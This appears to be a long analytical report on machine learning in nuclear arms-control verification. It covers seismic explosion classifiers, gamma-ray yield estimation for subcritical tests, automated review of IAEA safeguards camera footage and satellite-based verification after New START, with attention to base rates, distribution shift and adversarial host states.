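A magnitude 1.5 tremor in North Korea on 12 May 2010 shows how little data there may be to work with. It was two magnitude units below the level at which the data centre's mb:Ms screening begins. A 2015 report concluded that it was a small nuclear explosion, but a later study led by Columbia University seismologists concluded that it was probably an earthquake (*North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake*, 2016). That study, *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, placed the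 tremor about 4 to 10 kilometres from the site of the 2009 test. It compared P and S waves at stations within 400 kilometres, beginning with a single open station in northeast China, and fitted a formula to known earthquakes and explosions.

### Missed explosions against false alarms

An analyst with several weak signs needs a rule for combining them. An older Los Alamos method for this, the Event Categorization Matrix, describes each type of event by the typical values of its signs and how those values vary together, then tests whether a new event is typical of each type. It can be trained only on events for which every sign was measured, and such events are scarce.

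Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2025), in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, removed this restriction. If a past event lacks, say, a surface-wave magnitude, their program draws thousands of plausible values for it, given the measurements that do exist, and averages over them. For a new event it computes the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. A separate setting states how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the program chooses the answer with the smallest expected loss. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, it calls the event an explosion when

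*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed explosion. With equal losses the cutoff is one half. If a missed explosion counts as twice as bad, the cutoff falls to one third.

Koermer and colleagues tested the method on 280 real events: 155 chemical and nuclear explosions, 99 shallow earthquakes and 26 deep ones. Each event had up to five signs, such as its depth, its mb:Ms comparison and the complexity of its P wave at particular stations. Overall, 54 percent of the 1,400 possible entries were missing, and only 25 events had all five. The researchers split the data at random 250 times, each time training on 196 events and testing on the other 84.

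| Method | Explosions missed | False alarms | Accuracy | A flag multiplies the odds of an explosion by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, complete records only | 51% | 1% | 71% | about 50 |
| Bayesian, complete records only | 41% | 3% | 75% | about 20 |
| Bayesian, all records | 12% | 18% | 85% | about 5 |
| Bayesian, all records, missed explosion twice as bad | 9% | 24% | 85% | about 4 |

The last column, which is not from the study, divides the share of explosions caught by the share of innocent events flagged. Its first figure is rough because the published false-alarm rate is rounded to 1 percent. The column ranks the methods in the opposite order from accuracy. The Bayesian method ranks first on accuracy because more than half of the test events were explosions, so catching them counted heavily. In the earlier illustration of a year with 40,000 innocent events and one real test,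 an 18 percent false-alarm rate would produce 7,200 false alarms and a 1 percent rate would produce 400.

Neither method is fit to sort a whole bulletin alone. The Bayesian version is clearly better for an analyst who already has a short list and fears missing a test. A government that wants to accuse another would get much stronger evidence from a flag by the older method, although that method would miss half of all explosions. Koermer and colleagues say the losses can also be set to reduce false alarms, but the only unequal setting they tested reduces missed explosions.

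Their method assumes that measurements are missing at random, but they doubt this. Explosions with all five signs had a noticeably different average P-wave complexity at an Indian station from the explosions as a whole. Weak events leave fewer measurements, so the gaps are related to what the model is meant to learn. The method also checks whether an event that looks like an explosion is typical of past explosions. The two-way version labels an event that fails this check "not a detonation". When the program chooses among all three types, it can instead declare an outlier, which is more useful to an analyst because an unusual event ought to get a closer look.

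### Learning from a regional catalogue

Neural networks can learn directly from the recordings, without anyone choosing in advance which signs to look for, but they need far more examples. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 recordings of some 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest of the United States from 2002 to 2022. Analysts had sorted the events into earthquakes, explosions (mostly quarry blasts) and surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches, and noise was a fourth class.

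The researchers compared neural networks with random forests that used hand-designed features. On a test set with 2,000 recordings of each class, two networks that read spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time, reached 94 and 92 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for the best random forest. The networks also did well on 10,000 recent events chosen to resemble routine work. The probabilities they gave stayed above 0.9 when the signal was more than five times as strong as the noise and the source was within 20 kilometres, but their confidence fell sharply for weaker signals and for distances beyond 60 kilometres.

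That is a severe limit for treaty work because the test-ban network is so sparse that its nearest seismic station will usually be hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Kharita and colleagues attribute the decline to the noise and layout of the network rather than a bias in the model, so more training would not remove it.

Performance also fell when the data changed. A network trained on the regional catalogue often mistook surface events from other parts of the world for explosions. It also mistook explosions recorded at close range for surface events, because its training examples had mostly come from further away. Adding 1,866 recordings of foreign surface events and 2,502 of nearby explosions reduced the first error, but the second persisted until the researchers also changed how they combined the probabilities across a whole recording. This distribution shift arose among ordinary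 events such as quarry blasts and landslides, without anyone trying to mislead the model.

A later test of the recommended network used events it had not seen, in roughly their natural proportions, including 33,719 earthquakes and 3,490 explosions. The network misclassified 4,528 of the earthquakes, most of them as explosions, and correctly identified about 2,900 of the explosions. At least four in ten of the events it called explosions were earthquakes. When an earlier version was tested on a balanced set, at least 90 percent of the labels it assigned in each class were correct. Most of the difference arises because earthquakes are about ten times as common as explosions in the catalogue. They would be far more common still relative to nuclear tests.

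Some of these mistakes were the analysts' own. Kharita and colleagues asked six analysts to re-examine 17 events that were labelled as explosions but that the network had confidently classified as something else at more than two stations. The analysts agreed unanimously that five were mislabelled earthquakes, and confirmed only four as explosions. Several of the others resembled a kind of deep volcanic event for which the training data had no class. The researchers estimate that between 0.3 and 6 percent of the catalogue's explosion labels are wrong. A model cannot be shown to be more reliable than the labels used to score it, and labels for secret tests would be worse than labels for quarry blasts.

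One of the random forest's informative features was the hour of the day, because quarries blast during working hours. This feature helps a regional network clean up its catalogue, but it would be worthless as evidence against a state because it contains no information about the physics of the event.

### The zero-yield standard and gamma rays

Seismic models cannot assess the smallest nuclear tests. Experts often estimate that the test-ban network cannot detect explosions smaller than the equivalent of one tonne of TNT, but the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size.

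The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The usual reading is the zero-yield standard. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites the State Department's 2019 explanation that this standard rules out every test whose chain reaction becomes supercritical, however small the yield. A supercritical reaction grows by itself. Subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, remain legal. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, the negotiators agreed on this meaning, but the commission cites State Department fact sheets for this claim. During the talks, the United States first proposed allowing tests with yields equivalent to up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, and Britain proposed up to 45 kilograms.

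The standard came into dispute in 2019, when the United States alleged that Russia had conducted supercritical experiments, an accusation that no outside instrument can confirm or refute. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that such experiments release energy and would therefore violate the treaty.

de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose measuring afterwards, on the spot. States conduct these experiments underground, usually inside a closed steel vessel, and the radioactive debris stays there. Some of its gamma rays pass through the wall, so inspectors could record them with a detector outside. The more fission took place, the stronger the gamma rays from its products are, compared with those from the remaining plutonium. The model takes 82 such ratios and either judges whether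 the yield exceeded a limit or estimates the yield itself.

No state publishes measurements from such tests, so the researchers simulated them. They combined 1,000 yields with a range of conditions and five measurement times, then made ten copies of each result with different random noise, producing 66 million gamma-ray spectra. They compared six kinds of model and chose XGBoost, which adds up the output of many small decision trees.

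For a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model was right more than 95 percent of the time even when the true yield was within 100 grams of the limit. Its yield estimates had a mean error of 12.4 percent for measurements taken between a month and a year after the test, and 80 percent of the estimates were between 16.5 percent too low and 19.7 percent too high. Errors clustered near the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, the model cleared 2 percent of tests that had yielded 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 percent of those that had yielded 9 kilograms, so a state that complied but came close to the limit would face about that chance of a false accusation. Measuring for longer would reduce the noise, but not any error that comes from not knowing the conditions of the test.

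The model also does not directly test for what the standard prohibits, a supercritical reaction, because gamma rays reveal only how much fission took place. According to the researchers' earlier work, a yield above a few tens of grams can only come from a supercritical test, but below that, yield alone cannot show whether a test was supercritical. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore suggest that states consider a numerical limit on yield, which would be easier to verify. They are unsure whether even a limit of about one gram would restrain the established nuclear powers.

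### What the simulations assume

The simulations assume that the debris coats the inside of the vessel evenly, although other arrangements made little difference. They also assume that the plutonium always has the same composition, that at least a year passes between its separation and the test, and that the fission products are spread through the vessel in the same way as the plutonium. The simulated inspectors can place a good detector 20 centimetres from the vessel, and in most of the reported results they leave it there for a day.

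De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues also name four quantities that inspectors do not know and cannot always verify independently: the shielding between the debris and the detector, the time since the test, the mass of plutonium, and how the plutonium was arranged before the test. The simulations vary each of them within a chosen range. The model performed worst when it was trained on narrow ranges and tested on wider ones, so the researchers recommend training on broad ranges.

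The model's 95 percent success rate was measured on cases from the same simulator that produced its training examples. The result shows that the ratios contain enough information to recover the yield. But anything the simulator omits is missing from both the training and test cases, so the score stays high. Increasing the number of cases from 66 million to 660 million would not fix this problem.

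A second difficulty would remain even if the simulator were perfect. The researchers had no reason to favour one part of the range of conditions, so they spread their simulated cases across all of it, and the average error depends on that spread. In a real inspection, the host has set all the conditions and knows them, while the inspectors do not. The average error does not measure how the model performs under conditions chosen by a party with an interest in the result. Even an honest host's conditions might be easy or hard for the model, and inspectors could not tell which from the published accuracy.

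The researchers largely concede this. They write that training the model is the only part of the method that the verifying side fully controls. Their remedies outside the model are agreed transparency measures that let inspectors learn the mass of plutonium and the thickness of the vessel, and satellite images that narrow down the date of the test. They found that giving the model such facts as inputs improved its results for some yields. If a fact was wrong, though, the model would do worse than without it, so a host's unchecked declaration is a poor input.

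Real measurements would help with the first difficulty, and seismologists can get them from chemical explosions of known size. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Chemical explosions can't provide such data for gamma-ray models because they produce no fission products. Only a state that has conducted these experiments could supply the data, and it would choose which experiments to share.

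### A probability with reasons and a bare label

If a government tells others nothing except that its model has labelled an event an explosion, they can only rerun the model or refuse to believe it. They can do more when they have the evidence behind the conclusion, as with the 2009 North Korean test. The data centre based its conclusion on two magnitudes, a published line and a list of station readings, so Koch could discard one station, add seven others and show how the result changed. His corrections were unwelcome to anyone who relied on the rule, but he was plainly right to make them. Cohen and colleagues hold that decisions in this field must be "explainable and grounded in the physics-based reasoning experts already use", and this case is a good argument for their view.

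People can read how the random forest tested in the Pacific Northwest reached its classifications, but it was about five percentage points less accurate than the best network. That gap is a good reason to use a network to sort events but a poor reason to base an accusation on its output. Researchers can also use software to explain an opaque model's classifications afterward. Kharita and colleagues did this for four sample recordings and found that their network had relied on S waves for the earthquake and on low frequencies around the P wave for the explosion. The resulting maps make sense to a seismologist, but they show where the network found its evidence, not whether it weighed that evidence properly. The gamma-ray researchers likewise ranked their 82 ratios by influence, but the ranking cannot show whether the simulated vessel resembles the real one.

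A probability can also mislead if it is reported without the starting probability behind it. Koermer and colleagues took their program's starting probabilities from its training data, in which about 55 percent of events were explosions. If the program then gives a new event a 90 percent probability of being an explosion, the measurements have multiplied the odds by a little over seven. If the event instead came from a bulletin in which one in 40,000 events is a nuclear test, the same measurements would leave the chance that it was a test at about 1 in 5,400. An accuser could quote the 90 percent without saying anything false. It is more honest to give other governments the factor of seven, because it describes only the measurements, and each government can combine it with whatever else it knows.

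A bare label also doesn't show how bad each kind of mistake is assumed to be. Under the Bayesian rule, a government that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed test would need a 95 percent probability that a test took place before making an accusation. Another government could accept every seismic reading and still reject the figure of 19.

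## Automated review of camera footage at nuclear facilities

Safeguards cameras stand in the same building as the nuclear material, and their pictures are usually clear. The difficulty is finding the few that matter. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Machine learning now helps inspectors decide which footage to watch.

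### What inspectors look for

Cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material again at every visit. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory that also develops safeguards equipment, describes the aim as continuity of knowledge, meaning verifiable evidence that nothing has changed since the last inspection.

This matters most for spent fuel, the used fuel from a reactor, because it contains plutonium. While the fuel is in a cooling pond, inspectors can check its gamma rays, its neutrons and the faint blue light it gives off in the water. Operators later load it into heavy casks for dry storage, where it is hard to inspect again. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) explains that inspectors then depend on what they observed before the cask was shut, and on seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened it since. If the camera record fails at the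 wrong moment, an inspector may no longer know what a cask contains.

According to *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum et al., 2018), inspectors go through all the footage as a general check, to find a particular event, or to explain an anomaly that another sensor recorded. Moving a single cask from the pond to dry storage can take one to two weeks. The inspector, usually under time pressure, has to follow the cask from one camera's view to the next while people, cranes and other containers cross the scene. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini et al., 2021) reports that at some facilities, reviewing a month of footage takes several person-days.

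Nearly all footage from cameras at nuclear facilities shows ordinary work. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says on its page about its review tool *VideoZoom* that less than 0.01 percent of the pictures are relevant. A camera that takes one picture a second, as in the tests by Cui's team, produces about 2.6 million pictures in 30 days, of which fewer than 260 would be relevant.

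### From motion detection to object detection

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed footage with a program called General Advanced Review Software. The inspector marks areas of the picture where relevant events should happen, and the program lists the moments when something changes there. It also reports black pictures and gaps in the recording.

The program cannot identify what moved, so a worker who walks through the area sets it off just as a cask does. The Joint Research Centre points out a second weakness, that irregular activity may take place outside the areas where inspectors expect anything to happen. Its VideoZoom prototype instead detected changes across the whole picture and summarized them in layers, so that the inspector could zoom in on anything odd.

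An object-detection network identifies particular objects, such as casks, so software can report that a cask has moved and ignore workers. The network learns from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the casks. Its early layers compute simple features such as edges and shapes, and later layers combine these to identify objects. Cui and colleagues used a network called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which produces the boxes, the type of object in each and a confidence score in a single pass. Older methods proposed thousands of regions in each picture and classified them one by one. The researchers wanted a program light enough to run on an inspector's laptop.

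Training such a network from scratch takes thousands of labelled pictures, which inspectors don't have. So the researchers started from a network that others had trained on pictures of everyday objects such as dogs, cars and plates. They kept its general features and retrained the parts that decide what an object is.

The network's confidence scores also need a cutoff. Cui (2019), in *Safeguards Technology Development Program Annual Report of FY 2018*, reports that a cutoff of about 0.5 balances missed objects against false alarms, and that users who mainly want to avoid misses could go as low as 0.01. If the scores were true probabilities, the loss rule for explosion classifiers would set the cutoff at 0.01 for an agency that considers a missed cask 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, an IAEA presentation,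 also stressed the need to penalize missed events.

### Tests on spent-fuel casks

Researchers usually score these networks by average precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence cutoff for reporting a detection changes. A score of 100 percent means that some cutoff finds every object without a false alarm. A network that scores 90 percent may miss more or fewer than one cask in ten, depending on the cutoff.

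Brookhaven and Sandia National Laboratories, both in the United States, ran the first tests in 2018 without any pictures from safeguarded plants. Brookhaven used drums and other containers in a building where its staff package radioactive waste. Sandia moved white drums in and out of a dry concrete vault that stood in for a cooling pond. Cui's report lets readers compare networks trained on pictures of the building where they were tested with networks trained without such pictures.

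| Laboratory | Training pictures | Test pictures | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | About 425 from the test building | Test building | 83% |
| Brookhaven | From other places only | Test building | About 30% |
| Brookhaven | From other places, plus 25 from the test building | Test building | About 60% |
| Sandia, white container | From the test building | Test building | 91% |
| Sandia, white container | Phone pictures from other places | Phone pictures | 81% |
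| Sandia, white container | Phone pictures from other places | Test building | 18% |

Sandia's container looked the same throughout, but the surroundings and the camera differed, which is a severe distribution shift. In *But it Looks so Real!*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2022) found a related problem with models trained on artificial pictures, where the background had an unexpectedly large effect on performance.

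In the Brookhaven test, after the researchers added 100 to 150 pictures from the new building, the network did nearly as well as one trained entirely on pictures from that building. Inspectors could therefore adapt a model to each plant by labelling a modest number of pictures, but they would have to do so on site wherever the state does not let pictures leave.

Thomas and colleagues then collected 2,384 real surveillance pictures of spent-fuel casks in a joint project of the IAEA and the two laboratories. The pictures came from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities. They trained YOLO on roughly 1,900 of the pictures and tested it on the remaining 475. Mean average precision was 92.9 percent, and training on fewer pictures worked nearly as well.

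That is a good result for cameras the network has already learned from. The researchers picked the test pictures at random from the whole collection, so almost all of them must have come from cameras that also supplied training pictures. The test therefore resembles the first and fourth rows of the table much more than the second and last. To estimate how the network would do at a sixth facility, the researchers would have had to train it on pictures from four of the five facilities and test it on pictures from the fifth.

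Average precision also measures how well a network detects objects in individual pictures, while inspectors care about movements. A cask that stays in view for an hour appears in thousands of pictures, and one flag is enough to draw attention to it. If the network missed the cask in one picture in ten and the misses were independent, it would miss it in ten consecutive pictures only once in 10 billion cases. But successive misses usually share a cause, such as a crane blocking the view, so the true chance could be anywhere between one in 10 billion and one in ten. Measuring that chance requires a test that counts whole transfers.

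The IAEA's later work moved in that direction. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a second type of network, which processes images in sequence and had some initial success in marking when a cask enters or leaves a pool. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for CANDU plants, where reviewing cask transfers is an especially heavy burden. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, can be refueled without shutting down. Canada alone has 19 of them, and the IAEA uses installed equipment to cover their fuel loadings and transfers (Kanasewich, *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*).

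The 2024 system analyses pictures on the agency's servers as the cameras transmit them, flags cask movements in the inspectors' review software, and fills in a draft report for the inspector to check. In tests its accuracy was "far superior" to that of the usual motion-detection program. But the older program is easy to beat because it cannot recognize a cask at all, and the comparison does not show how many transfers the new system would miss.

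### A separate model for each camera

Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre argue in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that one general model will not work because the objects and activities of interest differ so much between types of facility. Labelling a large set of pictures for every facility would take too much effort, and the inspectorates cannot outsource the work because the footage is sensitive. In *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) had tried to reduce the labelling needed by mixing artificial pictures with a small number of real ones, with promising results in a laboratory.

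*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) describes a tool that has inspectors train the models themselves, with a separate model for every camera and every area of interest. A large network already trained on other images extracts the features, and a small classifier trained for that one view labels each image relevant or not. To reduce the inspector's labeling work, the program selects the images whose labels would improve the model most (active learning) and copies the inspector's labels to similar images (label propagation). The researchers then ran a validation campaign with the inspectorates.

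The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that in six months of footage the tool reduced the events for focused review from 700 to 11, "while still spotting everything that matters". The reduction is easy to confirm by counting. To check that the tool missed nothing important, someone has to review the same footage in full and compare the results, and even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems.

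Even if all 11 events were relevant and the tool missed none, this result alone could not rule out miss rates below about 24 percent with 95 percent confidence. A tool that misses 24 percent of relevant events would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 relevant events without a miss. The inspectorates can collect that many by pooling cameras, but each camera has its own model, so the pooled result would only show how the models perform on average.

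Like the older program, the tool relies on areas of interest. Its models are trained to recognize relevant activity where inspectors expect it, using footage from plants where, as far as anyone knows, nobody has diverted material. The cut from 700 events to 11 is therefore mainly evidence about routine movements. An irregular movement would be unlike the training examples and might happen outside the areas of interest.

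### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of operational use is in the European Union, where inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, check civilian nuclear material alongside the IAEA. In May 2026 the Joint Research Centre said Euratom's inspectors were rolling out a new tool for reviewing camera footage at installations across the EU. The inspectors keep full control over the outcome of each review.

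The IAEA also uses machine learning to review footage, but its use is harder to measure. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) presents the agency's recent review software as the successor to a two-decade-old program. The software plays footage from several cameras in sync and can accommodate machine learning, and the CANDU system works through it. According to the IAEA's workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), machine learning had already made the review of surveillance footage more efficient but could not replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told a symposium in December 2025 that machine learning was analysing hours of footage "right now", but that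 a human still had to make sure it was right.

Neither account gives the number of facilities or the rate of missed events. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a list of what the agency wants from donors, includes machine learning tools for verification among the 17 most urgent needs, so the agency was clearly still building up its use of such tools in January 2026.

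Newer general-purpose models, which handle pictures and text together, might reduce the reliance on expected events, because an inspector can search by typing a description of something no one trained the model to find. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried this with tools they built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They gathered pictures at a training exercise, processed them overnight and showed the results to the participants, who liked searching by text. This shows that the method is convenient, but it is little evidence of how often the method would overlook a cask.

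### Cameras in a building the inspected state runs

The inspectorate owns the camera footage, but the state's operator runs the building and controls the lighting, crane positions, cask types and work schedule. An honest operator regularly changes what the cameras see, for example by buying a new type of cask or putting up scaffolding, and the 2018 tests show how much a change of surroundings can affect a model. A dishonest operator could make the same changes to deceive inspectors, and the footage would not reveal the motive. The operator's activities also supply the training images, so they help determine what a model treats as normal.

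The published protections focus on the equipment and the data. Sandia develops tamper-indicating equipment, which lets an inspector see later that someone has opened it but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Sandia also works on authenticating data. In a signed recording, the camera uses a secret key to compute a code from each picture, and the reviewer's software checks that the code still matches the picture. The check fails if someone has altered the picture. Encryption, by contrast, keeps outsiders from viewing the footage.

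Other protections use one device to check another. Cui and colleagues placed cameras around Sandia's mock pond so that every area was in view of at least one. Seals on a cask give evidence independent of the pictures, and a radiation detector can register fuel that a camera does not show. When one of these sensors records something odd, inspectors review the footage from that time. The review software also reports black pictures and gaps, which show that a camera stopped working but not why.

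*Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* notes that seals and cameras can fail, by accident or through deliberate interference. In January 2026 the IAEA was asking for help to detect breaches of its unattended equipment quickly, and for future cameras that do not depend on visible light. The Joint Research Centre's *Advanced Safeguards Measurement, Monitoring, and Modelling Laboratory* describes work on laser-based systems and on camera platforms with several kinds of sensor.

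Even when every protection works, together they establish only that the picture is genuine, and a model can still misjudge a genuine picture. A valid signature does not correct a model that has never seen the new type of cask, or that faces the 18 percent problem in a rearranged hall. An intact housing does not help if the movement takes place outside the area of interest. Farley and Katinas, in *Deep Deception*, showed at Sandia that image changes too slight for people to notice can flip a safeguards classifier's answer.

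Overlapping sensors help with these errors only if the sensors or their analysis differ, as when a camera is paired with a radiation detector whose readings don't go through the same model. Two cameras could fail at the same time if their small classifiers share one pretrained network.

### Inspector fatigue and missed movements

When a model flags an image, its opacity does less harm here than in seismology, because an inspector can tell within seconds whether the picture shows a cask and can present the same signed picture to the state. A false alarm wastes only a little time. Missing a movement is more serious, because the inspector then has no reason to look at that part of the recording.

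Inspectors miss things too. Cui and colleagues call manual review laborious and prone to errors, and a person who has watched cranes for three days will probably not be as alert as on the first morning. The right comparison is therefore with a tired inspector. Some invented numbers show how it can go. Suppose that an inspector working through 700 events notices a relevant one with probability 0.90. Suppose also that a model passes on 95 percent of relevant events, and that the inspector, with only 11 to examine, notices 99 percent of those. The chance of catching a relevant event is then

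0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

which is better than the inspector managed alone, for a small fraction of the work. If changed surroundings reduced the model's rate to 60 percent, the combined chance would fall to 0.59, far below the tired inspector's. The model has to pass on at least 91 percent of relevant events to be worth using as a filter, and a short list of events gives the inspector no hint that the rate has dropped.

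A state can also exploit a model's errors more easily than an inspector's. An inspector's lapses of attention are more or less random, so an operator can't plan around them. A model that overlooks a certain kind of scene will probably overlook it again next month, since the same program analyzes the same view. A model's misses would therefore be more worrying than an inspector's, even if their average miss rates were equal.

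As a simple safeguard, inspectors can review a random sample of the events the model discards. In the Joint Research Centre's example, the tool set aside 689 events. If the inspector also examined a random tenth of them, the total to review would be about 80 events, still far fewer than 700. The sample would have a 10 percent chance of including any single movement the model had missed, and a 65 percent chance of including at least one if a diversion took ten such movements. This assumes that the older motion detector had listed the movements. The operator could not know in advance which events the inspector would pick, and over time the agency could use the samples to measure the model's miss rate at each plant under working conditions.

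Manual review is hardly practical at some facilities. Wolfart and colleagues describe a growing number where inspectors need results in near real time, which the existing procedure struggles to deliver, and the IAEA describes a rising workload and strained budgets. Inspectors there may have to choose between a model's list and a review that comes too late. The agency can still keep the signed footage so that people, or a better model, can review it again if a doubt arises about a particular cask.

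## Satellite imagery as a substitute for inspectors

Inspectors need a state's permission to put a camera in its nuclear plant. Satellites need no permission, so they appeal to governments that no longer admit each other's inspectors. The United States and Russia were already in that position when New START expired in February 2026. How well satellite pictures can replace inspectors depends partly on what the other state is willing to show and who controls the pictures.

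### Cooperative technical means

Three months before the treaty lapsed, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed an interim agreement that both sides would verify by satellite. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton University. Matt Korda works at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, where he estimates the size of nuclear arsenals.

Under the proposal, both states would keep New START's limits. They would again tell each other how many missiles, bombers and warheads they had deployed, and where, and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty signed in 1979, is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both sides observed it until 1986, checking compliance with satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections.

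National technical means require only that the other state not interfere, whereas Morić and Korda's "cooperative technical means" would require it to display its weapons when a satellite passes overhead. For example, the inspecting side would choose a silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door during that window.

| Weapons | What the host would do | What satellites would check | What would stay uncertain |
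|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos and submarines | Open doors or hatches at a time the other side chooses | Whether a missile is inside | Whether the object is a decoy |
| Heavy bombers | Paint a code on the body or wings | Type, number and home base | Actual armament, which New START also ignored |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and expose them at their base | Number at the base | Number and location of those on patrol |
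| Warheads on a missile | Remove the missile's nose cover | Number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads | Whether a cone holds a warhead |
| Warheads in storage | Stop undeclared heavy traffic at the site | Traces of vehicles on the access roads | Movements of a few weapons |

Some of these checks would be near the limit of what commercial satellites can do. Their best pictures, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, show the inside of an open silo, but Morić and Korda are unsure whether the pictures can show if the silo is loaded. One satellite picture shows a submarine with five open missile tubes. The bump in each tube could be a missile canister or a seal that keeps water out.

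Government satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian missile launch, from which outside analysts worked out that US satellites could resolve about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think satellites that sharp could probably tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good weather. But they also see an advantage in commercial pictures, which a government could publish as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. That advantage may disappear when the question is whether a silo is loaded, because the only pictures sharp enough to answer it would be secret.

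It is easier to observe a missile being loaded than to tell whether one is already loaded. Loading requires cranes, special vehicles and extra guards, and a 2000 Sandia study estimated that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours. Commercial satellite images are already sharp enough to show the equipment. To avoid missing a loading, the parties would need images more often than once every 12 hours. Morić cites simulations from his earlier work in which commercial fleets could provide them.

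### What pattern recognition would add

Much of the machine learning in the proposal would analyze radar images. Radar satellites send microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can take pictures at night and through cloud. In these images, a program would find the aircraft at an air base, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to the base, and human inspectors would read the codes painted on the aircraft.

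Programs would also compare radar images of the same place from different days. The phase of an echo, meaning where in its cycle the wave is when it returns, depends on the distance to the ground. If the phases match on both days, the surface is probably undisturbed, and if they don't, something has moved it, perhaps a truck. Analysts used this method on fields near a Russian base at Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine and found the tracks of military vehicles. The IAEA uses it to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites. Morić and Korda propose having a program scan the surroundings of warhead stores this way and alert inspectors to anything unusual. The host could help by covering the access roads with compacted sand, which shows disturbance clearly.

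The painted codes would help verification more than the software, though, because reading a number off a wing is far easier than telling one type of aircraft from another. The host's cooperation replaces much of the recognition, but only for the weapons it chooses to mark. Analysts can use the codes to confirm that a declared bomber is where it should be, but an undeclared one would have no code, and finding it would still depend on recognition and ordinary intelligence.

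Morić and Korda present their scheme as second best to inspections, which they would like to see return. They expect satellites alone to be less likely to catch a violation, at least at first. Satellites cannot follow a truck carrying a few warheads, because they do not watch any place continuously. Nor can they establish whether a cone on a missile contains nuclear material. Inspectors under New START could check this with radiation detectors if the host had declared the cone non-nuclear. At best, a satellite count sets an upper limit on the number of warheads.

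The case for using satellite imagery instead of inspectors is that the alternative is probably no verification at all, and that inspections had gaps too. Inspectors rarely uncovered a direct violation. Russian bases had an hour before they had to lock down for an inspection, and US inspectors saw that this was often enough time to drive mobile launchers away.

Morić and Korda cite a US State Department report of January 2025 as evidence that satellites could catch large violations. In it, the department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty limits, even though inspections had stopped. This support is weaker than it seems because the department could draw on all of US intelligence, including what inspectors had learned in earlier years. And if Russia did stay within the limits, that is little evidence of how soon anyone would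 have noticed a violation.

They also argue that cheating gets harder to hide as it grows. Suppose satellites catch any one secret missile loading with probability 0.3. A single loading would escape notice 70 percent of the time, but the chance that 20 loadings would all escape is less than one in a thousand. That calculation assumes the misses are independent. If the satellites miss a loading because of something the host does deliberately, the host can do the same thing 20 times. The argument is much stronger for silos, bunkers and roads, which stay in place and give the satellites many chances to detect them.

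### How well programs recognize sites from above

Morić and Korda illustrate automatic recognition with images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, taken by the radar satellite TerraSAR-X in 2020. A program marked the aeroplanes and helicopters and sorted them by type. Morić and Korda give no error rates, so the example shows that the task is possible at one base but not how often the program would fail.

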